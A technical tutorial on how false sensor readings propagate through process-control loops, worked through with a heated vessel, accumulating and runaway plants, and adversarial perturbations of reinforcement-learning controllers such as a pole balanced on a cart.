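# How plant dynamics damp or amplify false sensor readings under learned control

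## What happens between a false sensor reading and an unsafe plant state?

Process control keeps physical quantities, such as the temperature of a reactor or the level in a tank, close to chosen values. A controller compares a measurement with the chosen value and adjusts a heater, valve or motor. The usual industrial controller is a short formula called PID, which uses the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Over the last decade, researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews such controllers for crystallisation, polymerisation and other chemical processes.

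When a reading is false because an instrument has failed or someone has tampered with it, either kind of controller issues a command suited to a different situation. Whether danger follows depends on the equipment as much as on the controller. A large body of water barely warms in ten seconds, while an unattended pole balanced on its end topples within seconds. *BALLAST* (2026), a paper on defending industrial control systems, criticises several AI-based attack detectors for treating the physical process as a source of data and ignoring its inertia and hard limits.

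### A heated vessel

The plant is the physical process under control. In this invented example, it is a vessel that holds 600 kg of water. Every second, 1 kg of water at 20 °C flows in and 1 kg flows out. A sensor reads the water temperature every 10 s. The actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, is an electric heater with a range of 0 to 240 kW. The setpoint, the temperature the controller has to maintain, is 60 °C. Maintaining it takes 160 kW, two thirds of full power. The safety limit is 63 °C.

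The vessel has a time constant of 600 s. Skogestad's textbook *Chemical and Energy Process Engineering* describes the time constant as a measure of a system's dominant inertia and defines it as the time the system takes to complete 63% of a change, after any initial delay. If the heater went to full power and stayed there, the water would reach about 72.6 °C after 600 s and eventually settle at 80 °C. It would complete 98% of the rise in four time constants, or 40 minutes. These figures are ordinary for such equipment. The textbook calculates a time constant of 1,200 s for a stirred tank twice as large, with the same flow and an electric heater. Replacing the electric heater with a steam-heated exchanger reduces the time constant to 800 s, because the exchanger gives off less heat as the tank warms.

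Sensors can respond much faster. Skogestad dipped a thermocouple into a cup of coffee and measured a time constant of about 0.3 s, so the example treats the thermometer as instantaneous. The example also leaves out delays in pipes and valves.

### The loop in two equations

Plant and controller act on each other in turn, which makes them a closed loop. Two equations describe it:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

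u(k) = π(x(k) + δ(k))

The letter k counts the readings, so in the example reading k+1 comes ten seconds after reading k. The plant's true state is x, which here is one temperature, though a distillation column may need hundreds of numbers. The command is u, here the fraction of full heater power, which the heater holds until the next reading. The function f represents the physics and gives the next state from the present state and command. The policy, π, turns readings into commands. The observation perturbation, δ, is the error in the reading.

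For the vessel, f works out as

x(k+1) = 0.9835 x(k) + 0.0165 (20 + 60 u(k)).

The term in brackets is the temperature at which the water would settle if the command stayed constant. In each ten-second step, the water temperature changes by 1.65% of the remaining difference. Bloor and colleagues add a term to f for disturbances, such as a change in the feed.

The perturbation δ enters the policy π but not the plant dynamics f, so a false reading can heat the water only by changing what the controller does with the heater. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same loop for learned robot and vehicle controllers, with randomness in f. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) also has the adversary change what the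 policy observes but not the true state.

Reinforcement learning produces π by repeated trials, usually in simulation. The training program runs the plant under a policy, typically a neural network, scores each step with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Researchers call the controller the agent, the plant the environment, a reading an observation, and a command an action. The return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counting for less.

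*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned policy that takes temperature readings from a simulated chemical reactor and outputs a valve opening between 0 and 1. Its reward falls when the concentration in the reactor strays from a reference value or when the valve opens wide. For the heated vessel, a natural reward would fall with the square of the temperature's distance from 60 °C. A policy trained this way on a single thermometer cannot tell a false 50 °C reading from a true one, so it outputs the same command for both.

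### One false reading, step by step

Suppose the water is at 60 °C and one reading is 50 °C. The trained policy commands full power at any reading of 55 °C or lower, which is sensible when the vessel is actually that cold. The false reading therefore raises the command from two thirds of full power to full power.

A reading of 30 °C would have produced the same 240 kW because that is the heater's limit, so beyond a certain point a larger error in the reading has no larger effect. All actuators have such limits. The University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* lecture gives the examples of a motor that accepts 0 to 3 volts and a car whose wheels steer at most 30 degrees either way, and notes that many actuators are also limited in how fast they can move. These limits also slow the later correction, and a controller that does not account for them can overshoot.

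For ten seconds the heater delivers 80 kW more than it should, which adds 800 kJ. Warming 600 kg of water by one degree takes about 2,400 kJ, so the temperature rises by a third of a degree. The next reading is correct at 60.33 °C, and the policy trims the power slightly. δ is back at zero, but the extra heat is still in the water and takes time to leave.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision at that step. For example, if the heater is already at full power while the vessel warms up from cold, a reading ten degrees too low doesn't change the command. This holds for the case they describe, a policy that uses only the latest reading. A controller with memory, such as a PID controller that adds up past errors, can carry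 a false reading into later commands even when the immediate command stays the same.

### Command error, state deviation and safety margin

Three quantities in the example are easy to confuse. The command error, 80 kW, is the difference between the command issued and the one a correct reading would have produced. The state deviation, 0.33 °C after ten seconds, is the difference between the plant's true state with and without the perturbation. The safety margin is the distance from the true state to the nearest safety limit, and it shrinks from 3 °C to 2.67 °C.

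If the single reading is instead ten degrees too high, the policy switches the heater off. The command error doubles to 160 kW and the water ends up 0.66 °C too cool, but the margin grows to 3.66 °C because the vessel has only an upper limit. A much smaller command error can use up the whole margin if it lasts. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too low from now on, a policy that keeps the reading at 60 °C holds the water at the 63 °C limit. This takes 172 kW, a command error of only 12 kW. The outcome also depends on the starting temperature. In a vessel already at 62.8 °C, ten seconds at full power would be enough to cross the limit.

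Real plants have several limits, often both above and below the normal operating range. In *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013) falsified sensor readings in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, under conventional controllers with proportional and integral terms. In that model, normal operation keeps the reactor pressure below 2,895 kPa, and the plant shuts itself down at 3,000 kPa. Liquid levels have both a minimum and a maximum, so a deviation in either direction can reduce the margin to a limit. Some sustained falsifications caused a shutdown, while others made the plant more expensive or less steady to run without ever bringing it to a limit.

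A policy's training reward is a poor measure of the plant's safety margin. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned controllers violated their safety constraints under perturbed observations with no drop in task reward.

### Single errors, lasting errors and frozen readings

We assume throughout that someone can alter or block some of the readings but cannot change the plant or the policy. Krotofil and Cárdenas restrict their study in the same way, although they note that an attacker might also modify the commands on their way to the actuators. A change to the plant itself moves the state whatever the policy does, whereas a false reading affects the state only through the policy and the actuator. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes how falsified measurements disturb a chemical process through its feedback control, with no physical damage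 to the equipment. False readings caused by instrument faults affect the plant in the same way.

In the simplest case, δ differs from zero at only one reading. A sustained bias keeps δ at the same value for many readings, as with the thermometer that always reads 3 °C low. The policy then steers towards the wrong temperature for as long as the bias lasts. Under a learned policy, the plant may not settle at exactly 63 °C, because standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that a plant settles at its setpoint, as Bloor and colleagues note.

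A frozen reading is an old value that the controller keeps using because no new one arrives to overwrite it in memory. Krotofil and Cárdenas model a blocked sensor signal this way. If the reading freezes at step m, the error afterwards is δ(k) = x(m) − x(k), which starts at zero and grows only as the plant moves. In a vessel at a steady 60 °C, a frozen thermometer does no harm until something else changes, such as the feed temperature, and the policy fails to respond.

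A frozen level reading hid the overfilling of a petrol tank at an English fuel depot on 11 December 2005. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* report, the level display stopped rising at 03:05 while petrol was still flowing into the tank. The alarms depended on the same gauge, so they did not sound, and a separate high-level switch also failed. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof of the tank. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00, injuring over 40 people. Nobody had attacked the gauge, and human operators were managing the filling without a learned controller.

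### Plants that settle, accumulate or run away

Unlike the heated vessel, the Buncefield tank had nothing inside it to slow the rise, and no controller could change that. In *How to Improve Automation by Understanding Self-Regulating Process Dynamics*, McMillan sorts plants by a simple test in which an engineer takes the controller out of the loop, changes the command by a fixed amount and watches how the plant responds.

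Some plants slow down and settle at a new value. The heated vessel does this because warmer water carries more heat out with it. At full power, however, it settles at 80 °C, which is 17 degrees above the limit, so settling does not guarantee safety. Settling can also take too long to help. McMillan observes that large, well-mixed vessels respond so slowly that their temperature seems to climb in a straight line over the period in which a controller acts.

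Other plants accumulate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Operability of Processes* (2006) uses a tank with a pumped outlet, whose level h obeys

A dh/dt = F_in − F_out,

where A is the tank's cross-section and the two F terms are the flows in and out. The level does not appear on the right-hand side, so a rising level does nothing to slow its own rise. In a tank of 10 square metres, one surplus litre per second adds 36 cm every hour until the tank overflows. The remedy in the MIT lecture is to measure the level and let it govern the outlet, after which the tank settles much as the vessel does. The settling then comes entirely from the sensor and the controller, and it disappears when the level reading freezes.

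In a runaway plant, a displacement causes further displacement in the same direction. This happens in a reactor if a rise in temperature makes the chemical reaction give off heat faster than the cooling can remove it. Instrumentation Tools' *Runaway Processes* gives the textbook example of a stick balanced upright on a moving cart. In Skogestad's first-order equation, a runaway plant has a negative time constant, so the solution grows exponentially. Runaway plants usually have a far shorter time scale than the vessel. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) simulates a pole on a cart in steps of 5 ms, under a conventional controller computed from the plant's equations. A complete run of 2,000 steps covers ten seconds, which is the interval between two readings of the vessel's thermometer.

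If one false reading nudges each plant and the old command then returns and stays fixed, the vessel drifts back to 60 °C, the tank stays at its new level, and the stick keeps falling. A controller with correct readings can hold all three steady, within the limits of its actuators, but only the vessel recovers without one.

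## How far does one false reading move a simple plant, and how long does the effect last?

A linear controller changes its command in proportion to the sensor reading, which engineers call proportional control. With such a controller, two numbers determine how far a false reading moves the plant and how fast the effect fades.

The textbooks and lecture notes cited below all cover conventional controllers, and the figures for the vessel are calculations. A trained neural network is rarely linear over its whole range. But if its output varies smoothly, and the true temperature and the reading both stay close to 60 °C, its slope near the setpoint can serve as the gain of a proportional controller.

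### The deviation formula

It is easiest to measure everything from the resting condition. From here on, x is the water temperature minus 60 °C, and u is the heater command minus the 160 kW that holds the water there. We also express u in degrees, so that u = 1 means enough extra power to keep the water one degree warmer for good. For this vessel that is 4 kW. The loop becomes

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k)

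u(k) = −g (x(k) + δ(k)).

The number a is the fraction of a displacement that remains after ten seconds if the heater power stays fixed. The textbook chapter *Linear Systems* gives a general formula for converting a continuous plant into discrete steps, which for the vessel yields a = e^(−10/600) = 0.9835 and b = 1 − a = 0.0165. The gain g describes how strongly the policy reacts. With g = 5, the policy adds 20 kW for every degree the reading falls below 60 °C, and the heater reaches full power when the reading is 56 °C.

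Now compare two runs of the same vessel, with the same starting temperature and the same changes in the feed. In one run the policy receives correct readings, and in the other it receives false ones. Subtracting the first run from the second leaves the state deviation, e:

e(k+1) = a e(k) − b g (e(k) + δ(k)) = p e(k) − b g δ(k), where p = a − b g.

The feed changes cancel because they are identical in both runs, so the formula also holds while the vessel's state is changing, as long as the loop stays linear. This is the superposition principle. Lanari's *Control basics II* uses it to treat the setpoint, the disturbances and the measurement noise separately and then add their effects.

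The product b g is the size of the initial change in water temperature, in degrees per degree of sensor error. The minus sign in front of it means a reading that is too low warms the water. The number p is a forgetting factor, the fraction of a deviation that remains one reading later. In the vessel, b g is 0.083 and p is 0.901.

### One reading, six readings, a permanent error

Suppose one reading is 1 °C too low. The policy adds 20 kW for ten seconds, or 200 kJ, and the water ends up 0.083 °C warmer than it should be. The next reading is correct, and the deviation starts to shrink. After n more readings it is

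0.083 × 0.901ⁿ °C.

Half of the effect has gone after about 66 s, and nine tenths after 220 s. MIT's *Introduction to Feedback System Design* (2016) derives the same pattern for any first-order system that receives a single pulse. The response jumps and then decays, with each value a fixed fraction of the previous one.

When several readings are false, each one adds its own push, and the older pushes have had longer to fade:

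e(n) = −b g [δ(n−1) + p δ(n−2) + p² δ(n−3) + …].

Six readings in a row that are 1 °C too low raise the temperature by 0.39 °C. The rise would be 0.50 °C if the effect of each reading did not fade. Over periods much shorter than the loop takes to recover, the rise depends mostly on the size of the error multiplied by its duration. One reading that is 3 °C too low warms the water by 0.25 °C, and three readings that are 1 °C too low warm it by 0.22 °C. *Linear Systems* illustrates this by comparing a linear system's responses to pulses of equal area but different widths. As the pulses get narrower, the responses approach a single curve.

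If the error never ends, the pushes form a geometric series with the sum

b g / (1 − p) = g / (1 + g) = 5/6.

A thermometer that always reads 1 °C too low therefore leaves the water 0.83 °C too warm. The margin in this vessel is 3 °C, so under this policy only a permanent error of about 3.6 °C would bring the water to the limit. The heater could supply the power needed, which would jump from 160 to 232 kW and then fall to 172 kW as the water warmed.

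In the previous section, a permanent error of 3 °C reached the limit because the assumed policy held the reading at exactly 60 °C. A proportional controller leaves a gap between the reading and the setpoint, and that gap keeps the extra heat on. With a 1 °C error, the water settles at 60.83 °C and the reading at 59.83 °C. A controller with an integral term, which adds up past gaps, keeps adjusting until the gap closes. Stanford's *Integral action* proves that such a loop brings a constant difference between setpoint and reading to zero. If the reading is false by a constant amount, the true temperature therefore ends up wrong by that full amount.

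### The same error in a plant that accumulates or runs away

A lasting error has a different final effect in the other two kinds of plant. Two more invented plants allow a fair comparison because they respond to the same command at almost the same initial speed as the vessel. The accumulating plant has a = 1 and b = 0.0167, so a displacement neither grows nor shrinks by itself. The runaway plant has a = 1.0168 and b = 0.0168, so a displacement grows by 1.68% every ten seconds. The policy has g = 5 in all three cases, and every sensor error is 1 °C.

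| Plant | Deviation after one false reading | Half of it gone after | Deviation under a permanent error | Formula for the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated vessel | 0.083 °C | 66 s | 0.83 °C | g/(1+g) |
| Accumulating | 0.083 °C | 80 s | 1.00 °C | 1 |
| Runaway | 0.084 °C | 100 s | 1.25 °C | g/(g−1) |

One false reading affects the three plants in much the same way, because ten seconds is too short for their own dynamics to matter. The permanent error affects them differently because they differ in the command they need to stay still.

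In the vessel, warmer water loses more heat, which pulls the temperature back towards the true setpoint while the policy pushes it towards the false one, so the water settles between the two. An accumulating plant stops moving only when the policy stops pushing. This happens when the false reading equals the setpoint, which leaves the true state off by the whole error. Jechura (2017), in *Analysis of Feedback Control Systems*, finds this full offset for a pure accumulator under proportional control, whatever the gain.

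In the runaway plant, the policy has to push back against the displacement, and it does so only if the reading is on the same side of the setpoint as the true temperature. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too low, the plant rests 1.25 °C above the setpoint and the thermometer shows 0.25 °C above it. The policy multiplies that 0.25 by five, and the resulting command exactly cancels the plant's tendency to move further from the setpoint.

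A weaker policy would make the permanent deviation much larger. It is 2 °C at g = 2 and 6 °C at g = 1.2, and at g = 1 or below the policy cannot hold the plant. Sala's *Unstable 1st order system (bioreactor)* analyses a real example, a reactor for growing cells in which the biomass x follows dx/dt = 0.4x + u near the operating point. A proportional controller stabilises it only if its gain exceeds 0.4. With a gain of 2, five times that minimum, a constant error in the biomass reading would displace the true value by 1.25 times the error, as in the table.

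### The plant's time constant and the loop's

The vessel's own time constant is 600 s, so if the heater power stayed fixed, half of a temperature deviation would remain after 416 s. Under the policy, half remains after 66 s, because each correct reading shows the extra warmth and the policy cuts the power. The deviation shrinks by 9.9% in every ten-second step. Five sixths of that reduction comes from the policy and one sixth from the water's own heat loss.

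The closed loop therefore has its own time constant, which the lecture notes *Feedback and P-control* derive as τ/(1+g) for a first-order plant, where τ is the plant's time constant. For the vessel this gives 100 s. The formula assumes continuous measurement, and with readings every ten seconds the time constant is 96 s. The continuous formula becomes τ/g for the accumulating plant, or 120 s, and τ/(g−1) for the runaway plant, or 150 s. Without control, a displacement in the runaway plant grows with a time constant of 600 s, and the closed loop makes it shrink instead.

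It might seem that a more forceful policy would always be the better protection, since it shortens the recovery. But the same gain multiplies the false reading. For the vessel and an error of 1 °C, the trade works out as follows:

| Gain g | Deviation after one false reading | Half of it gone after | Deviation under a permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 °C | 206 s | 0.50 °C |
| 5 | 0.083 °C | 66 s | 0.83 °C |
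| 10 | 0.165 °C | 35 s | 0.91 °C |
| 20 | 0.331 °C | 16 s | 0.95 °C |

Raising the gain from 5 to 20 makes the first push four times as large and the recovery four times as fast, but the total deviation over all later readings rises only from 0.83 to 0.95. The higher gain is worse if a brief peak could open a relief valve, but it may be better if product quality suffers more from a long, mild deviation. Higher gain also needs stronger actuators. At g = 20, an error of 1 °C already drives the heater to full power.

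More inertia reduces the initial effect of a false reading but doesn't change the final effect of a permanent error. In a vessel with twice the water but the same flow and policy, one reading wrong by 1 °C moves the water temperature only 0.041 °C, and half of that disappears in about 136 s. A permanent 1 °C error still moves it 0.83 °C. Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control* similarly notes that after a setpoint change, the final gap between setpoint and plant depends on the gain but not on the time constant. A larger vessel drifts more slowly, so operators have more time to notice a biased thermometer.

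### Why a good controller has to trust its sensor

The gain helps the controller resist real disturbances. If the feed becomes 6 °C colder, the water eventually cools by 6 °C without a controller, but by only 1 °C with g = 5, or one sixth of the disturbance. The same policy passes on five sixths of a permanent sensor error. The two fractions add up to one at any gain.

*Control Theory Tutorial* states this as a general identity, S + T = 1. For the vessel with slow signals, S is the share of a disturbance that remains after control and T is the share of a sensor error that reaches the plant, so lowering one raises the other. In the runaway plant, T is 1.25 and S is −0.25, which still add up to 1.

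MIT's notes give the example of a robot that must stop one metre from a wall. If it runs on a timer, larger wheels will carry it too far. If it stops when its light sensor registers a certain brightness from a lamp on the wall, larger wheels make no difference, but a brighter lamp stops it too early. Feedback has made the robot's stopping point depend on its sensor instead of its wheels. The notes justify this tradeoff on cost, because an accurate sensor is usually cheaper than an accurate actuator or a constant environment, but that argument assumes the sensor is accurate.

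The notes also describe a crane whose position accumulates as it travels along a track. A steady wind displaces the crane by an amount inversely proportional to the gain, so a higher gain reduces the displacement. If the position sensor has a constant error instead, then by the same equations the crane is off by the full error at every gain, because the controller has no information it could use to correct the error.

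### Errors that alternate and errors that last

So far all the errors have had the same sign. Suppose instead that the thermometer alternates every ten seconds between reading 1 °C too low and 1 °C too high. The heater then supplies 20 kW too much for ten seconds and 20 kW too little for the next ten, so the shortfall cancels almost all the excess heat. The water temperature swings 0.043 °C either side of its proper value, about one nineteenth of the deviation that a permanent 1 °C error causes.

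The loop acts as a low-pass filter, passing slow changes in the sensor error through to the plant and weakening fast ones. If the error varies smoothly between +1 °C and −1 °C once an hour, the water temperature follows with swings of 0.82 °C, nearly as large as the shift caused by a constant error. With a ten-minute cycle the swings shrink to 0.59 °C, and with a two-minute cycle to 0.16 °C. The transition from passing changes to weakening them occurs at periods of several minutes because the loop's time constant is about a minute and a half.

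The effect of random errors falls in between. If each reading has an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the water temperature varies with a standard deviation of about 0.19 °C. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, though runs of the same sign still occur by chance.

All these cases follow from the weights in the sum for a series of readings. For the vessel, the weights are b g, b g times p, b g times p squared and so on, all positive, so errors of the same sign add up. If no single error exceeds 1 °C, no sequence of errors can move the vessel further than a constant error of 1 °C does. The limit is 0.83 °C, however long the errors continue.

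A controller should respond to disturbances but ignore sensor errors, and control engineers use low-pass filtering to reconcile these demands. Lanari, in *Performance*, points out that the two demands can be met in different frequency ranges. Setpoints usually change slowly, so the controller should respond strongly to slow signals. *The classical viewpoint* adds that measurement noise tends to be fast, so the controller can respond weakly to fast signals. This works well for electrical noise in a thermometer, but it gives no protection against drift or bias, because those errors are slow and the controller has to respond to slow signals. From the reading alone, it cannot tell whether the thermometer has drifted down by a degree or the water has cooled by a degree.

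### Plants with several variables

A chemical reactor has temperatures, levels and concentrations that affect each other, so x becomes a list of numbers, and a, b and g become matrices A, B and G. The deviation then follows

e(k+1) = M e(k) − B G δ(k), where M = A − B G.

Adding up the pushes works as before, with powers of M in place of powers of p:

e(n) = −[B G δ(n−1) + M B G δ(n−2) + M² B G δ(n−3) + …].

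If the loop is stable, the sum for a permanent error δ approaches −(I − M)⁻¹ B G δ, where I is the identity matrix. The product B G still describes the initial effect, with each column showing how far an error in one sensor moves every variable in the plant.

A single number no longer describes how the deviation fades, because M has several eigenvalues, each belonging to a pattern of movement called a mode. *Linear Systems* gives the example of two masses joined by springs, which can swing together or against each other. Each eigenvalue has the same role for its mode as p had before. The deviation dies out only if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below one, and the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude determines how long the last traces remain.

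A permanent input can also cause a lasting error in a different variable from the one it entered. MIT's *Matrix PID* (2025) analyzes a steering loop with an integral term, in which a constant drift acts on the distance from the desired path. The controller brings the distance error back to zero but leaves a permanent error in the heading. That drift is a physical disturbance, but the matrix formula allows the same result with a false reading, so a biased sensor may cause an error in a quantity that nobody is comparing with that sensor.

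A controller with memory needs the matrix form even when the plant has only one temperature, because the accumulated error counts as a second variable. The same is true of a learned policy that uses several past readings.

### Where the linear calculation stops

The calculation works best for small movements. *Linear Systems* tests the approximation on a simulated car that reaches a four-degree hill under a conventional proportional-integral cruise controller. The linear model predicts nearly the same speed as the full model because the car's speed stays close to the one at which the linear model was fitted.

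Large sensor errors take the vessel outside this range even when the water temperature has barely changed. For a reading 10 °C too low, the linear formula predicts that the water will warm by 0.83 °C, but the heater reaches its maximum power, so the water warms by only 0.33 °C, as given in the previous section.

An estimate based on the policy's slope at 60 °C can also be too low. Suppose a trained policy jumps from 160 kW to full power when the reading drops below 59.9 °C. An error of 0.2 °C would then do as much harm at the first step as a 4 °C error does under the proportional policy. The slope at exactly 60 °C would not show this jump, so a learned controller's gain has to be checked over the whole range of readings it might receive, including readings that do not match the plant's true state.

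The vessel is also unusually easy to control, because its heater and thermometer respond at once and the water has no tendency to oscillate. In a loop with a delay or a resonance, even correct readings can lead to badly timed corrections, and the effect of a false reading may no longer decay steadily from one reading to the next. The University of Illinois' *Proportional (P) Control* lecture warns that a high gain can excite dynamics that the model left out, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control* gives an example in which too much gain makes the loop unstable.

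## What makes feedback amplify a perturbation?

Under the proportional policy of the previous section, no sequence of reading errors up to 1 °C can change the heated vessel's temperature by more than 0.83 °C. This limit depends on four features of the loop: the gain is moderate, the heater and thermometer respond at once, the plant settles by itself, and the policy uses only the latest reading. Without these features, feedback can turn a small reading error into a larger temperature deviation, or into one that keeps growing.

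The figures for the vessel and related systems again come from calculations that use simple formulas in place of a trained policy. Most of the theorems concern controllers that engineers design from the plant's equations. The pendulum experiment described below, however, used a trained neural network.

### A steep policy

A trained policy can respond gently over most of its range and very sharply in a few places. Its sharpness is its Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

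|π(y) − π(y′)| ≤ L |y − y′|

holds for every pair of readings y and y′. L is the steepest slope anywhere on the policy, so a reading error of size ε changes the command by at most Lε. Over a limited range of readings, the steepest local slope gives a tighter bound.

The policy in the previous section that jumps to full power at 59.9 °C is an extreme case. Even if its power rose evenly as the reading fell from 60 to 59.9 °C, the slope would be 800 kW per degree, compared with 20 kW per degree for the policy with g = 5. A sensor error of 0.1 °C would then warm the water by more than 0.3 °C within ten seconds.

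Steepness can also make later corrections overshoot. With readings every ten seconds, the forgetting factor p = a − b g becomes negative once g exceeds about 60, and the deviation then changes sign at every reading. Above g = 120, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the oscillation grows until the heater reaches its limits.

At g = 100 the loop is still stable, and a constant error changes the water temperature by 0.99 times the error, much as before. But errors that alternate in sign every ten seconds now change the temperature by five times their size, so an error of 0.03 °C causes swings of 0.15 °C. At g = 5 the same pattern changed the temperature by only 4% of the error.

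### Resonance

Many loops oscillate on their way to rest, and a second-order equation describes the simplest of them:

x″ + 2ζωₙx′ + ωₙ²x = −ωₙ²δ.

Here ωₙ is the natural frequency, and the damping ratio ζ describes how quickly an oscillation dies out. If the reading error varies at exactly the natural frequency, the first and third terms cancel. The damping term alone must then balance the error, which requires a swing of 1/(2ζ) times the error's size, or five times for ζ = 0.1. Errors near this frequency are magnified to some degree whenever ζ is below about 0.7.

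The heated vessel becomes such a loop if its controller only integrates, for example by raising the heater power by 10 kW per minute for each degree the reading is below 60 °C. The power keeps rising while the water is too cold, so it is well above the required level when the water reaches the setpoint. At this gain, the damping ratio is 0.1 and the natural period is 12.6 minutes.

A reading error that swings by 0.5 °C either way with that period eventually makes the water swing by 2.5 °C, which uses most of the 3 °C margin. With a two-minute period the water moves by only 0.013 °C, and with a one-hour period by 0.52 °C. Resonance builds up gradually, and the swing reaches about half its final size after one full cycle.

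A sudden constant error excites the same oscillation. If the thermometer starts reading 1 °C too low, the water rises to 1.73 °C above the setpoint before settling at 1 °C above it. Adding a proportional term with g = 5 raises the damping ratio to 0.6 and reduces the magnification at the 12.6-minute period from 5 to about 1.2. A stronger response to the latest reading makes this loop safer, although it made the loop with the steep policy less safe.

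### Delay

A thermometer some distance down a pipe measures water that left the vessel a while ago. The simplest model of such a loop is

x′(t) = −r x(t − d),

where d is the delay and r is the rate at which the policy corrects a displacement. For the accumulating plant of the previous section with g = 5, r is 5/600, or 1/120 per second.

Substituting e^(λt) into the equation gives λ = −r e^(−λd). If rd is at most 1/e (about 0.37), this has a real, negative solution, and a displacement can fade without changing sign. Above 1/e every solution is complex, so the plant oscillates. When rd reaches π/2 (about 1.57), the corrections arrive a quarter of a cycle late and push the plant further in the direction it is already moving. The oscillation then no longer fades, and above π/2 it grows.

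With the accumulating plant and a gain of g = 5, the loop begins to oscillate at a delay of 44 s and becomes unstable at 188 s. Raising the gain to 20 lowers these thresholds to 11 s and 47 s. The loop can amplify false readings even while it is stable. At g = 5 and a delay of 150 s, it still settles, but it amplifies reading errors with a period of about 11 minutes almost fivefold. A frozen reading is an extreme case, because its delay increases by one second every second.

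### Growth before decay

With several interacting states, a deviation can grow for a while even though the loop is stable and every later reading is correct. Take two variables that each lose a tenth of their deviation per step, with the first also pushing the second:

v(k+1) = 0.9 v(k)

w(k+1) = 0.9 w(k) + 0.5 v(k).

Suppose a false reading displaces v by 1 and leaves w at rest. After nine steps, v has shrunk to 0.39, but w has risen to 1.94 and only then starts to fall. If the false readings continue and add 0.1 to v at every step, v settles at 1 and w at 5.

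Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* bounds the effect of an initial displacement in a linear system by multiplying its size by β(t) = ‖e^(tA)‖. This is the largest factor by which the system can scale any initial displacement by time t. Because the system is stable, β eventually goes to zero, but it can rise above one first. In the discrete notation of the previous section, such growth is possible exactly when M lengthens some deviation in a single step, even though all its eigenvalues are smaller than one in magnitude.

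The amount of growth depends on the units of v and w, which might be a temperature and a pressure. For safety, it makes sense to express each variable as a fraction of its own margin. Temporary growth is then dangerous if it carries a variable past its limit before decay begins.

### Memory in the controller

How long a controller with memory keeps acting on a false reading depends on the kind of memory.

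Suppose the vessel's thermometer sticks at 59 °C for two minutes. The integrating controller from the resonance example raises the heating power by 20 kW over that time, and the water ends up half a degree too warm. Once the thermometer works again, the extra 20 kW remains in the controller's running total until readings above 60 °C remove it. The water therefore keeps warming for another two minutes, to almost 1 °C above the setpoint, and later swings to 0.7 °C below it. About half of the peak deviation arises after the last false reading. Under the proportional policy with g = 5, the same fault warms the water by nearly as much, 0.9 °C, but the water starts cooling as soon as the readings are correct.

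Designers of learned controllers often give the policy several recent readings so it can work out how fast the plant is moving. A false reading then stays in the input until newer readings replace it. If the policy averages six readings, the error has a weaker but longer effect, and the heater supplies an extra 3.3 kW for a minute instead of 20 kW for ten seconds. A policy that relies on differences between readings can instead amplify the error. On a balancing pole with readings every 5 ms, an angle error of 0.001 radians looks like a rotation of 0.2 radians per second, followed by an equal false rotation the other way.

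Recurrent neural networks feed part of their output or internal state back into the next step, so their memory has no fixed length. *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator* (2025) analyses a network that estimates a plant's state from the new measurement and its own previous estimate. A wrong estimate can therefore affect the next one even if the new measurement is correct. The paper derives stability conditions for the estimation error, starting with the case of no measurement noise. A controller that used the estimates would add a second feedback loop, through the plant.

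### Actuator limits and states beyond recovery

The heater's limit protected the vessel because, once the heater reached that limit, a larger reading error did not increase the effect. In a runaway plant, the actuator's limit can also make recovery impossible.

Take the runaway plant of the previous section and suppose its actuator can offset a displacement of at most 2 °C:

600 x′ = x + u, with u between −2 and 2.

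If x exceeds 2, the right-hand side is positive even at u = −2, so the displacement keeps growing whatever the policy does. If the safety limit is 3 °C above the setpoint, a plant at 2.5 °C is still within the limit but will cross it in about seven minutes, even with correct readings and the strongest possible opposing command. The distance to the safety limit therefore overstates the plant's real margin, because control is lost once the displacement passes 2 °C.

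The actuator limit also creates a sharp threshold in the size of the reading error, which is 1.6 °C under the proportional policy with g = 5. A thermometer that permanently reads 1.5 °C too low leaves the plant at rest 1.9 °C above its setpoint. At 1.7 °C too low, the linear formula predicts a resting point 2.1 °C above the setpoint, but the actuator isn't strong enough to hold the plant there, so the plant runs away. The policy can still bring the plant back if the false readings end before the displacement passes 2 °C.

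### A learned adversary and a pendulum

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Gupta and Yang (2018) ran an early experiment with a trained policy on an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart. Their simulator, Roboschool, came with a neural network already trained to keep the pole upright. The network received five readings: the cart's position and speed, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle θ, and the pole's rate of rotation. It output the force on the cart.

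Gupta and Yang then trained a second neural network, the adversary, to add an error to the reading of sin θ at each step. They limited the error to 0.0158, twice the standard deviation of sin θ in undisturbed runs. Near the upright position, this equals about 0.9 degrees of tilt. Each run lasted 1,000 steps or until the pole leaned more than 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees), about thirteen times the largest allowed error.

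For roughly the first 1,900 runs, the adversary's errors had little effect, and the controller earned close to its maximum reward. The adversary then learned to degrade control sharply by changing how it chose errors in response to the pendulum's state. The bound on each error stayed the same throughout, so the size of the errors alone cannot explain the difference.

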